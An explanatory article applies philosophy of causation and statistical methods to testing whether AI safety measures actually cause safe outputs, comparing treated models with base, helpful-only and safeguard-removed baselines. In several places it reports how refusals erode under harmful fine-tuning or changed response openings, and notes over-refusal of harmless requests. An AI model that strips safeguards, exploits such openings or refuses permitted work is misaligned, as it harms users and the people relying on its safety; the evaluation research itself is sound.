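# How to show that an AI safety measure caused safe behaviour when the untreated model was already mostly safe

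## Why does a safe output not show that a safety measure worked?

Developers add safety measures to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make their outputs less harmful. A measure may be extra training, a method that makes the model refuse certain requests, an instruction that precedes every conversation (a system prompt), or a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. To evaluate a measure, testers commonly send the model a set of harmful requests and count how often it responds safely. This count describes the model's behaviour with the measure in place, but it cannot alone show whether the measure caused that behaviour.

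Suppose a model with a new safety measure responds safely to 99.5% of test requests, and the same model without the measure responds safely to 99% of them. Out of 1,000 requests, the untreated model gives 10 harmful outputs and the treated model gives 5. If the difference is real and the measure caused it, the measure has halved the number of harmful outputs, which may be valuable. But the net gain is five safe outputs per thousand, and a reader who saw only the 99.5% figure might credit the measure with all 995.

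Some real models respond harmlessly to almost all clearly harmful requests in tests. *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic's August 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4.1, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% (plus or minus 0.29 points) on requests that clearly violate the company's usage policy. Each trial consisted of one user message and one response. The rate for the later Claude Opus 4.5 was 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Both rates are for models that had completed all of Anthropic's training, so we can't tell from them which part of that training the safety depends on.

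### How a model comes to refuse, and how testers measure harm

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run a very large body of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the word that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in ordinary writing. The developers then train it to behave as an assistant, using instructions paired with good responses and often people's ratings of its responses. Safety training adds material about harmful requests so that the model becomes more likely to decline them. In practice, developers often mix the assistant and safety material, so these stages overlap.

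*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that can use tools such as web search, trained a model to refuse harmful requests. The training set contained 80 harmful requests from a public collection, each paired with one of eight short refusals. It also contained 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. The training went through the whole set three times. The study then tested the model on 296 harmful requests that were not in the training set, so that it could not score well merely by repeating memorised pairs.

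The harm rate is the share of trials in which a judge finds the output harmful. It has a definite meaning only for a stated set of prompts and a stated judge. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) illustrates both choices, though it measures refusals rather than harm. The study tested how further training on school mathematics affects a model's refusals, using 420 harmful prompts from three public collections and 350 harmless prompts to detect over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). A second language model, from a different family than the tested model, read each response and decided whether it was a refusal. The study didn't use a program that searches for stock phrases of apology, because such a program misses refusals in models that have undergone further training, and misses more of them in some models than in others. This could bias a comparison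 of treated and untreated models, since they may well phrase refusals differently.

Refusal rate and harm rate also measure different things. A model can fail to refuse and still write nothing harmful, for instance because it rambles or misunderstands the request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore records both whether each response refuses and whether it contains harmful content.

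### What an explanation needs besides high probability

Someone who credits the measure with the 99.5% is relying on an idea about explanation that once had distinguished support. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel treated an explanation as an argument from general laws and particular facts to the event being explained. If the law has no exceptions, the conclusion follows with certainty. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do so. If the law is statistical, the conclusion follows only with high probability. In Hempel's example, John Jones was almost certain to recover quickly from a streptococcus infection because he had received penicillin and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel required any acceptable explanation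 of why an event occurred to show that the event "was to be expected", if not definitely, then "at least with reasonable probability".

One could argue in the same way that a language model's output was almost certain to be safe because the model had safety training, and almost all outputs of models with that training are safe. The premises may all be true, and they make the conclusion highly probable.

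In 1971, the American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon replied in *Statistical Explanation* with arguments that have this form but explain nothing. The first adapts the penicillin case. Jones has a cold and takes vitamin C. Nearly everyone who does so recovers within seven days, so his recovery in that time was to be expected. But almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. (Salmon took the medical claim from a 1961 Consumer Reports book, but the logic of the example would hold even if the claim were wrong.) In the second, a patient's neurotic symptoms improve after long psychoanalysis, as they do for a substantial percentage of such patients. But many neurotic people improve without any therapy.

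This difficulty also arises with exceptionless laws. Salmon had thought that only statistical laws caused it, until the philosopher Henry Kyburg gave him a counterexample. In Kyburg's example, a sample of table salt is said to dissolve in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all samples of salt under a dissolving spell dissolve in water. Salmon added a similar example, in which John Jones is said to have avoided pregnancy last year because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who regularly takes them avoids pregnancy. He also borrowed a joke about a man who stands moaning at the corner of Broadway and Forty-second Street in New York and tells a passer-by that he is keeping the wild tigers away. When the passer-by objects that there are no wild tigers around, the man takes their absence as evidence that he is doing a good job.

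In nearly all these cases the outcome is equally probable with or without the cited factor. Salt dissolves without a spell, men who take no pills do not become pregnant, and Times Square has no tigers even when nobody moans. The psychoanalysis case is slightly different because Salmon wrote that he did not know whether patients in analysis improve more often than people without treatment. He said one must know this before accepting the explanation. This case is the closest to the usual position of an AI tester, who may know that the treated model is 99.5% safe but have no figure for the untreated one.

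A defender of Hempel could reply that in 1965 he called high probability necessary but not sufficient, and said that an explanation must also rest on general laws. But each of Salmon's arguments contains a generalisation of the kind Hempel required. A defender could still deny that a sentence about men and birth control pills is a law of nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that this denial needs a principled basis. Salmon also argued that even if Hempel's conditions are merely necessary, a large family of failures with one common defect calls for a further condition that excludes it. Philosophers still disagree about whether to add to Hempel's account or give it up. This disagreement matters little for evaluating safety measures, because either way a high probability of the outcome is not enough for an explanation.

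Observing the same result in more treated cases does not show that the treatment caused it. Hempel remarked in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that a claim that a therapy caused an improvement needs support from similar results in similar cases, to rule out coincidence. This guards against relying on one lucky patient, but if "similar cases" means only treated cases, a tester can collect any number of them without learning what the treatment contributes. A thousand recoveries within a week among people who took vitamin C are similar results in similar cases, and so are 995 safe outputs from a treated model.

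Salmon's first repair, which he regarded as only a starting point, was to require that the event be substantially more probable given the cited facts than it was before. Whether a change looks substantial can depend on which outputs are counted. In the running example, the share of safe outputs rises from 99% to 99.5%, which looks trivial, but the same change halves the share of harmful outputs, from 1% to 0.5%. If the difference is genuine, the example therefore differs from the hexed salt case, because the measure may have supplied some of the safety that was not there beforehand.

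The pill does nothing for John Jones, but it may well explain why his wife did not become pregnant. Likewise, a safety measure that makes no difference in one test, because the model already refuses or because hardly any model would grant the requests, can still make a large difference elsewhere.

### Safe, safer, and in need of the measure

Reports of safety tests can easily conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the model is safe, that the measure made it safer, and that the measure is needed.

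The claim that the model is safe concerns only the treated model. It is true if the model's harm rate, on prompts like those it will receive in use, is below the level that the people responsible accept. Hempel's style of argument works well for this purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on the next output needs a prediction, and a premise about a measure that had no effect does not make the prediction worse. Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

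A safety measure made a model safer if the model's harm rate is lower with the measure than without it, and the measure caused the difference. Anthropic made roughly this type of comparison in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. The model already had high harmless response rates without a system prompt, and it handled harmful requests even better on Anthropic's own chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

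A safety measure is needed if the model would be too harmful to use once the developers removed the measure and changed nothing else. This depends on how much harm a company accepts, as well as on the harm rates with and without the measure. In the running example, suppose the measure did cause the fall from 1% to 0.5%. A company that accepts a harm rate of 0.7% needs the measure, but one that accepts 2% does not, even though the measure improved the model. For a company that accepts only 0.1%, the model is still not safe, although the measure halved the harm rate.

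Safe behaviour in 99% of trials without the measure is good evidence that the model is safe. It does not show whether the measure adds anything, because the measure could remove none, half or nearly all of the remaining harm. It also does not show whether anyone needs the measure. At a 1% failure rate, a million harmful requests would produce 10,000 harmful outputs, which a developer may reasonably consider far too many.

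A safety measure can get credit for safe behaviour that the model already had. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that one base model refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests before any assistant training, so a safety method applied to that model would score well even if it did nothing. Outsiders often cannot check whether a released model's safe behaviour came from a safety measure. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared several companies' assistants and found that their refusals varied widely, with one assistant complying with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. It could not trace the differences to causes because the companies do not disclose their training data and procedures. Researchers who train their own models can compare results with and without a safety measure. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did this with base models and found that attacks succeeded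 9.89% of the time without added safety material and 2.92% or 1.01% of the time with it, depending on the version.

If a developer credits a filter with safety that comes from careful selection of training text, they may pay for a second filter and cut back on selecting the text. A measure that doesn't improve safety can also do harm. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found that responses that opened with an apology went on to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The harmless requests could include a question about how to stop a running computer program. A method with that effect would add very little safety to a model that was already safe, and would make it much less useful.

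Crediting the wrong safety measure is most dangerous when conditions change, because protection lasts only as long as whatever produces it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to open a response to a harmful request with a refusal. The probability fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07 after further training on harmful data. A developer who attributes a model's safety to an outside filter, when it comes from the model's own refusals, has no reason to expect such training to make the model less safe. A low harm rate can also rise without retraining. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports a base model that gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one opening of the response and to 42.4% with another that differed by a few characters. If someone had added a safety measure that had no effect,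 the model would still have responded safely in 99.8% of trials with the first opening, but in fewer than 58% with the second.

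## When is a difference in harm rates evidence of a cause?

If an untreated model fails in 1% of trials and a treated one in 0.5%, the outcome's probability differs with and without the measure. Salmon called this relation statistical relevance and built his account of explanation on it. Take a reference class A (the set of cases in question), an outcome B and a factor C. The factor is statistically relevant to the outcome within A if

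P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B among the members of A. In the running example, let A be a set of trials of which half use the treated model and half the untreated one. Let B be a harmful output and C the presence of the measure. Then P(B | A) is 0.75% and P(B | A and C) is 0.5%, so the measure is relevant.

Neither probability has to be high, which suits the study of rare harms. Salmon's example was paresis, a brain disease caused by syphilis. Hempel's account requires that a doctor could have expected the disease in a particular patient, but only a small percentage of people with untreated latent syphilis develop it. Nobody else does, however, and for Salmon this was enough for syphilis to explain the disease.

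### Dividing the cases

An overall harm rate can combine prompts on which a measure has a large effect with prompts on which it has none. Salmon's method for separating such cases is to divide the reference class by any factor that changes the probability of the outcome. He considered the chance that a man named John Smith will be alive in ten years. That chance is different for Americans in general, for 42-year-old American men, for steeplejacks of that age and sex, and for such steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer, so each of these divisions is worth making. Eye colour does not change the chance for steeplejacks with lung cancer, so the method ignores it. The division is complete when no further factor would change the probability within any class. Each class is then homogeneous, and together they form a homogeneous partition. Salmon also required that classes with the same probability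 be merged.

People must be able to establish the dividing factor without knowing the outcome. Otherwise a tester could divide the outputs into harmful and safe ones and get perfectly homogeneous classes that explain nothing. Testers should therefore divide prompts into plain and hard ones before reading the outputs under test.

Suppose testers send the same 10,000 prompts to an untreated and a treated model. (These figures are invented, and the rates are lower than in the running example.)

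| Prompts | Number | Harmful outputs, untreated | Harmful outputs, treated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9,900 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 points |
| Hard | 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 40 points |
| All | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 10 (0.1%) | 0.4 points |

If no other factor matters, Salmon's partition has three classes: plain prompts with either model, hard prompts with the untreated model, and hard prompts with the treated model. The measure is irrelevant to whether a plain prompt gets a safe answer, just as a magic spell is irrelevant to whether salt dissolves, but it is highly relevant on hard prompts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances* that a variable can be irrelevant for some values of the other variables and relevant for others.

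The overall reduction of 0.4 points is the 40-point reduction multiplied by the 1% share of hard prompts. With the same two models, the overall reduction would be 4 points if hard prompts made up 10% of the set. So an overall difference in harm rates depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the measure.

Salmon also proposed measuring how far a class is from being homogeneous by taking four times the variance of the probabilities within it, which gives a number from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of treated and untreated trials, this number is 0.16 for the hard prompts and only about 0.005 for the whole set. Knowing which model produced an output therefore helps a good deal in predicting harm on hard prompts, but hardly at all on a prompt picked at random from the whole set.

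### Relevance without causation

Storms are more common after a barometer falls, so the barometer reading is statistically relevant to storms, but it does not cause them. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Salmon dealt with such cases through screening off, an idea he took from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A factor D screens off C from B within A if

P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

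Once people know that the pressure has dropped across the region, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm. But because barometers can malfunction, learning the pressure still changes the probability for someone who already knows the reading. The pressure therefore screens off the reading, and Salmon's rule was that a screened-off factor has no explanatory value.

A useless safety measure can look effective if it is used where hard requests are less common. Suppose a company runs a filter on its consumer app but not on the service it sells to programmers. The filter does nothing, and both services produce harmful outputs for 0.1% of plain requests and 10% of hard ones. If 1% of requests to the app are hard, compared with 10% of requests to the programmers' service, the harm rate is about 0.2% with the filter and 1.1% without it. The type of request screens off the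 filter, meaning that among requests of the same type, the harm rate is the same with or without it.

But a real cause can also be screened off from its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the example of unprotected sex, assuming that it causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people with HIV, those who got it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than the others, so infection screens off unprotected sex from AIDS. Similarly, safety training might work by making a model open its answers with a refusal. If testers compared only answers that open with a refusal, the trained model might look no safer than the untrained one, and they would wrongly conclude that the training did nothing.

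Unequal mixtures of cases can even reverse a difference. Suppose staff switch on a measure mainly for requests that look suspicious, with these results:

| Prompts | Harmful outputs, untreated | Harmful outputs, treated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Hard | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 18 of 100 (18%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

The treated model does better than the untreated model on both plain and hard prompts, but worse overall, because 80 of its 100 prompts were hard. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The measure is statistically relevant whether or not we divide the data by prompt type, but with opposite signs, and we cannot tell from the definition of relevance which sign to believe.

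In 1971 Salmon thought he could deal with the barometer without a separate concept of cause, but he later changed his mind. His 1980 article *Probabilistic Causality* criticised three theories of causation based on probabilities, including Reichenbach's. One counterexample, which he credited to Ellis Crasnow, concerns an office worker named Brown who on some mornings takes the 7:30 bus instead of the 8:30. On exactly those mornings his secretary has coffee ready and a visitor arrives early. The bus ride meets all of Reichenbach's probabilistic conditions for being the common cause of the coffee and the visit, but it causes neither. The common cause is an appointment the secretary made by telephone the day before. Salmon concluded that probabilistic relevance alone is not enough for causation, and looked for the missing element in the physical processes that connect causes to effects.

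### Holding other causes fixed

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, proposed a condition that links probabilities to causes without trying to define causes away. C causes E if and only if

P(E | C and K) > P(E | K) for every K,

where each K is one complete combination of the other causes and preventives of E, present or absent. K leaves out the steps by which C itself produces E, which avoids the mistake in the HIV case. Applied to a safety measure, E is a safe output, and K includes the difficulty of the prompt and anything else that affects safety.

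Her condition also covers cases where a cause seems to lower the probability of its effect. Salmon imagined someone randomly drawing a piece of either polonium or uranium, which give a high count on a Geiger counter with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The overall probability of a high count is 0.5, so drawing the uranium lowers it. Yet if the counter then gives a high count, the uranium caused it. Cartwright replied that uranium raises the probability once we hold fixed whether polonium is present. Likewise, if a company uses a weak filter only where it has no strong one, harm will be more common where the weak filter is used, even if that filter prevents some harm.

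As first stated, the condition gives the wrong result for the 10,000 prompts. The untreated model is always safe on plain prompts, so the measure cannot raise the probability of safety there and would not count as a cause of safety at all. Cartwright amended the condition so that the probability may be 1 both with and without the cause in a given background, provided it is below 1 without the cause in some other background.

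It matters which factors a tester holds fixed. Cartwright's example is Berkeley's graduate school, which was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a larger share of them than of men. The difference largely disappeared when researchers compared applicants department by department, because women tended to apply to departments with high rejection rates. This counts as a defence because applying to such a department makes rejection more likely. If the difference had disappeared only when the researchers divided applicants by roller-skating ability, the university could not have used that as a defence.

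So a tester needs some causal knowledge to gain more. Cartwright accepted this. The word "cause" appears on both sides of her condition, and she held that two worlds could have the same statistics but different causal laws. A tester therefore cannot tell from a table of harm rates what caused a difference without also knowing something about what makes prompts dangerous.

A tester does not need to know every cause of harmful outputs. The philosopher David Papineau pointed out in *Probabilities and Causes* (1985) that a causal conclusion requires control only of those other causes that are correlated with the factor under study. Unknown differences in metabolism may affect who gets lung cancer, but if they are unrelated to smoking, they do not undermine the conclusion that smoking causes it. Papineau therefore treated differences in probability as evidence of causation, not as causation itself.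 His point explains why it is so useful to send the same prompts to both models. Both then receive the same mixture of plain and hard prompts, so the mixture cannot produce the difference in harm rates, even if the testers don't know which prompts are hard.

### What an intervention adds

In 1971, Salmon had already appealed to experiments. In one of his examples, two actors fall ill after eating spoiled food and the theatre cancels the performance. Even if we know about the food, the cancellation is further evidence that the actors are ill, so it raises the probability of illness. To show that the cancellation does not cause the illness, Salmon imagined an experiment in which the play is cancelled or performed with substitutes regardless of anyone's health. Cancellation would then make no difference to the probability of illness.

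Shalizi remarks that Salmon understood this distinction but had no notation for it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later provided one. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. In the example of the useless filter, the observed harm rates were 0.2% with it and 1.1% without it. If the two services receive equal numbers of requests, the overall harm rate will be about 0.64% whether the company switches the filter on or off for everyone.

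The philosopher James Woodward made such interventions central to his theory of causation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y or its probability, at least in some circumstances. An intervention must override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to the other causes of Y. An engineer who turns off a filter and shortens the system prompt at the same time has not intervened on the filter in this sense, because the shorter prompt could affect harm on its own.

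On this view, explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. In *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, Woodward (2025) argues that a probability below 1 never explains an individual outcome, and that theories which give only probabilities explain those probabilities. If so, a safety measure could explain why a model's probability of harm is 0.5% instead of 1% without explaining any particular safe answer. Woodward acknowledges that most philosophers who have written on the question disagree. A tester does not need to settle it to test whether the measure lowers the harm rate.

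### Average effects and random assignment

Statisticians define the effect of an intervention by comparing potential outcomes. For each trial i, let Yᵢ(1) be the result with the measure and Yᵢ(0) the result without it, with 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. The effect of the measure in that trial is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which is −1 if the measure prevents harm, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it causes harm. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all the trials. In the example with 10,000 prompts, it is −0.4 percentage points overall and −40 points among the hard prompts.

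Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of one trial, because each trial takes place either with the measure or without it. Running the same prompt through both models comes close, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two runs of one model can differ. What testers observe is the harm rate in a treated group and in an untreated group. The difference between these rates has two parts:

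observed difference = average effect on the treated group + (harm rate the treated group would have had without the measure − harm rate of the untreated group).

The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed anyway. The useless filter has an average effect of zero, so the whole observed difference of about 0.9 points comes from the part in brackets.

Random assignment deals with this second part. If the company tosses a coin for each incoming request to decide whether the filter is on, the toss does not depend on how dangerous the request is. The bracket is then zero on average, and the observed difference is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. This works for every characteristic of the requests, including those nobody has thought of, so the tester does not need Cartwright's complete list of other causes. The two groups can still differ by luck in a single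 experiment, though large differences become less likely as the number of requests grows. The effect may also be different for another population of requests.

### Effects that cancel out

A measure can have effects even when its average effect is zero. In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow gave the example of contraceptive pills, which can cause thrombosis (blood clots in the veins or arteries) but also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the overall rate of thrombosis unchanged.

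Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of thrombosis is 1% for women who neither take the pill nor become pregnant, 3% for women who become pregnant, and 2% for women on the pill, none of whom become pregnant. If half of the women not on the pill become pregnant, their average risk is 2%, the same as for women on the pill. A perfectly randomised trial would find no average effect. But the pill doubles the risk for women who would not have become pregnant without it, and lowers the risk by a third for those who would have.

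Cartwright's condition has trouble with this case. The pill's direct harm shows up when we compare non-pregnant women who take it with non-pregnant women who don't. But her rule leaves pregnancy out of the background factors because the pill affects it. She conceded in the 1979 paper that this exclusion was too strong. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) discusses the pills as part of a wider challenge to the assumption that there is always a single fact about whether one thing causes another. In Hesslow's case, it is more informative to say that the pill raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another than to insist on a yes or a no.

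A safety measure could have opposing effects on different kinds of request. Suppose 1% of requests ask bluntly for something harmful and another 1% ask for the same thing as part of a story. The measure reduces harmful outputs from 50% to 10% on the blunt requests but increases them from 10% to 50% on the story requests, perhaps because training taught the model that only blunt requests are dangerous. The average effect over all requests is zero. Testers would see both effects only if they thought to measure each type separately.

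### Every background, or only the average?

Philosophers disagree about whether such a measure counts as a cause of safety. Cartwright required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background, a condition later writers called contextual unanimity. If a factor sometimes fails to do so, she argued, there must be a reason, such as a correlation or interaction with another cause. For example, swallowing an acid or an alkali alone can kill, but swallowing both may do no harm. She would describe this with narrower causal claims, such as "acid without alkali causes death". Medical research sometimes arrives at claims of this kind. David Cox (2004) recounts how a doctor in 1941 noticed that the mothers of several newborns with the same malformation had been pregnant during a rubella epidemic. Many later studies showed that rubella causes the malformation only if the mother catches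 it in the first three months of pregnancy and has not been exposed to it before.

The philosopher John Dupré objected in 1984 that Cartwright's condition is too strict. Suppose a few people have a rare gene that makes smoking lower their risk of lung cancer. Under her condition, smoking would then not count as a cause of lung cancer in the population as a whole. Dupré thought this absurd. He held that a cause needs only to raise the probability of its effect on average, in a sample that fairly represents the other causal factors. This average is also closer to what a randomised trial measures.

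Ellery Eells, whose 1991 theory Hitchcock (1993) called the best developed of its kind, defended unanimity. He replied that an average depends on how common each background is. If the rare gene became common enough, the average effect of smoking could reverse, and Dupré would have to say that smoking no longer caused lung cancer, though its effect on people with and without the gene had not changed. Brian Skyrms had proposed a compromise in 1980, under which a cause must raise the probability in at least one background and lower it in none. The measure that works on hard prompts and leaves plain ones alone passes this test, but the one that backfires on fiction fails because it makes safe behaviour less likely on those prompts.

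Holding the known causes fixed may not be enough for any of these conditions, because cases that share those causes can still differ in other ways that matter. *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation* (2004) argues along these lines that contextual unanimity cannot replace Salmon's requirement of homogeneity, and that homogeneity must be combined with a causal model.

The choice between the two standards for a safety measure depends on whether the mix of requests will stay the same. A developer who wants to know how many harmful outputs a measure will prevent next month needs the average effect, weighted by the requests users send. But people who want harmful outputs can change what they send. If they discover that fictional requests now work better and send three times as many, the measure whose average effect was zero will add 0.8 percentage points to the harm rate. A developer guarding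 against such users needs something close to Skyrms's condition, which means looking for types of request on which the measure increases harm, however rare they are in the test set.

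## Which untreated model should be the baseline, and how safe is it?

An average treatment effect compares outcomes with and without a measure, so a tester has to decide what counts as the untreated model. If the measure is a filter or a system prompt, the tester can switch it off without changing the model. The tester can't undo safety training this way, because it changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned. The tester therefore needs a second model to stand in for the untreated one, and there are several candidates.

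### Candidates for the untreated model

Many developers release the base model alongside the finished assistant, which makes it a convenient baseline. But the difference in harm rate between the two includes the effects of all the training after pretraining (the initial training to predict text). Ordinary assistant training may also change how a model responds to harmful requests, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the safety material.

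Researchers can isolate the effect of the safety material by training an assistant from the same base model without it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) trained models on a general set of instructions plus between 0 and 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. The model trained with no safety examples was particularly unsafe, and models trained with a few hundred, about 3% of the training set, were substantially safer. The base model and general instructions were the same, so the added examples probably caused the improvement, although they also made training slightly longer, a problem that matched control arms address.

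Training sets can contain safety data that nobody added deliberately. Bianchi and colleagues also examined Guanaco, an assistant trained on Open Assistant, a public set of conversations. Because Guanaco refused many harmful instructions, they inferred that the conversations included some safety data. A tester who treated Guanaco as a baseline with no safety training would underestimate a safety measure's effect.

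The label "instruct", which developers give to models that have had assistant training, also doesn't show how safe a model is. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested several such models on 20 harmful prompts and found compliance rates from 15% for a small Gemma model to 95% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Almost any safety-trained model would look good compared with the Mistral model, but few would look much better than the Gemma model.

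A helpful-only model follows instructions, including harmful ones. It is a different baseline from an assistant trained without safety data, which may still refuse some requests because of what it learned in pretraining. The helpful-only baseline shows how much harm a model would do if it did whatever users asked.

Another option is to take the finished model and remove its safeguards. This shows what could happen if someone else removed them, which matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of research by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, also calls these models "helpful-only". It is better to use a separate term for them, because removing safeguards can also damage other abilities.

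Finally, a tester can compare a new release with the previous one. This shows users whether the product has become safer, but the two releases usually differ in more than their safety training. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) studied three releases from one family of models that accept images and found a sudden change in how they refuse harmless requests. The comparison could not identify the cause because the releases differed in their safety training, image-processing component, method of dividing text into units and pretraining data.

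Refusal rates also change between releases, and sometimes they fall. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models from several companies and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. The study's harm scale put refusals in its lowest category, so a new release could score worse than the old one simply because it attempted more answers, or score the same because more careful answers made up for fewer refusals.

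### Refusal before safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested researchers' common assumption that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. If that were true, a base model would refuse almost nothing, and later training would deserve credit for a finished model's whole refusal rate. The study used three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). It sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to each base model and to a chat version of each. A program counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

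On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately. Assuming a baseline of zero would credit chat training with all 90 percentage points, but it added only 42 compared with the base models. Kissane and colleagues warned against relying heavily on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's responses. They also tested only three models. They later learned that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in two other base models, Llama 2 and Gemma 1.

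The researchers then found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When they strengthened this pattern, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and a pattern taken from the chat model also worked in the base model. When they suppressed the pattern in the Qwen and Gemma base models, the refusals almost disappeared. They concluded that chat training in these two families had reinforced an existing mechanism.

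The result was different for LLaMA 1, where suppressing the pattern did not stop the base model's refusals. The base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but often in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising explanations. Chat training may therefore have given this model new ways of refusing. But LLaMA 1 was a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that this weakness could also explain the difference.

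### Why the 48% is disputed

Readers of the post questioned whether all three models were untreated. Lawrence Chan pointed out that modern pretraining data is often filtered or partly written by language models. Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was pretrained partly on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on examples of people giving instructions, according to its technical report. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this was also true of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered the pretraining data of Gemma 2 to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If such steps make a model refuse more, a base model's refusals are partly the result of a safety measure, and comparing the base model with the finished model leaves out that measure's effect.

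Chatbot text can also enter pretraining data by accident, because people post it on websites that developers later collect. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 study of web text, counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, including "as a large language model", in successive collections of web pages. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. Not every page with such a phrase came from a chatbot, and the study did not count refusals, but the increase makes it plausible that newer base models were trained on many refusals written by chatbots.

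Leaked chatbot text cannot be the whole explanation, because older base models refuse some harmful requests without having read any. The web text used to train LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet its base version refused about half of the harmful requests. A follow-up check found that the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a model whose pretraining data is public, refused 13%. We can't tell from these models how much leaked text adds to refusals in newer ones, because the newer models also differ in ability and in the rest of their data.

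A base model could learn to refuse from ordinary writing in simpler ways, since people on the internet often write that they cannot help or don't know how to do something. The prompts in these tests also labelled the reply as coming from an "assistant", and a base model predicts what such a character would probably say. One commenter said that a base model would likely write much less scrupulous replies for a "henchman".

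Pythia's refusal rate also depended heavily on the prompt. It was 13% when the prompt contained only the request and labels for the user and the assistant, and 100% when the prompt also described an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Kissane and colleagues left this description out when they tested LLaMA 1 so that it would not influence the result. Guanaco ran with an almost identical description, which could account for some of the refusals that Bianchi and colleagues attributed to its training data. A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt, and a tester who uses a base model as the baseline should try several prompt formats.

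A program that searches for stock phrases misses some refusals. Kissane and colleagues expected this to be a particular problem with base models, so 48% may be too low. But such a program also counts a response as a refusal when the response apologises and then gives the harmful information. The researchers checked some responses by reading them. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that stock phrases are a less reliable sign of refusal in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

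Even if refusals are counted perfectly, a model's harm rate can be lower than the rate at which it fails to refuse. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same responses with one judge for compliance and another for harm, and compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates. The two scores agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because smaller models write less coherently and confuse the judges. The base models in the 2024 study, which failed to refuse 52% of harmful requests, may therefore have had a lower harm rate.

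### Refusing because of incompetence

Some of the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia were what Kissane and colleagues called "incompetent refusals", in which the model declines because it supposedly does not understand the request or cannot carry it out. Many of the refusals behind Pythia's 100% rate were of this type. The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests suggests that general confusion does not explain most of the 48%, since a confused model would probably have declined many harmless requests too. However, the 3% rate does not rule out incompetent refusals that occur mainly with harmful requests.

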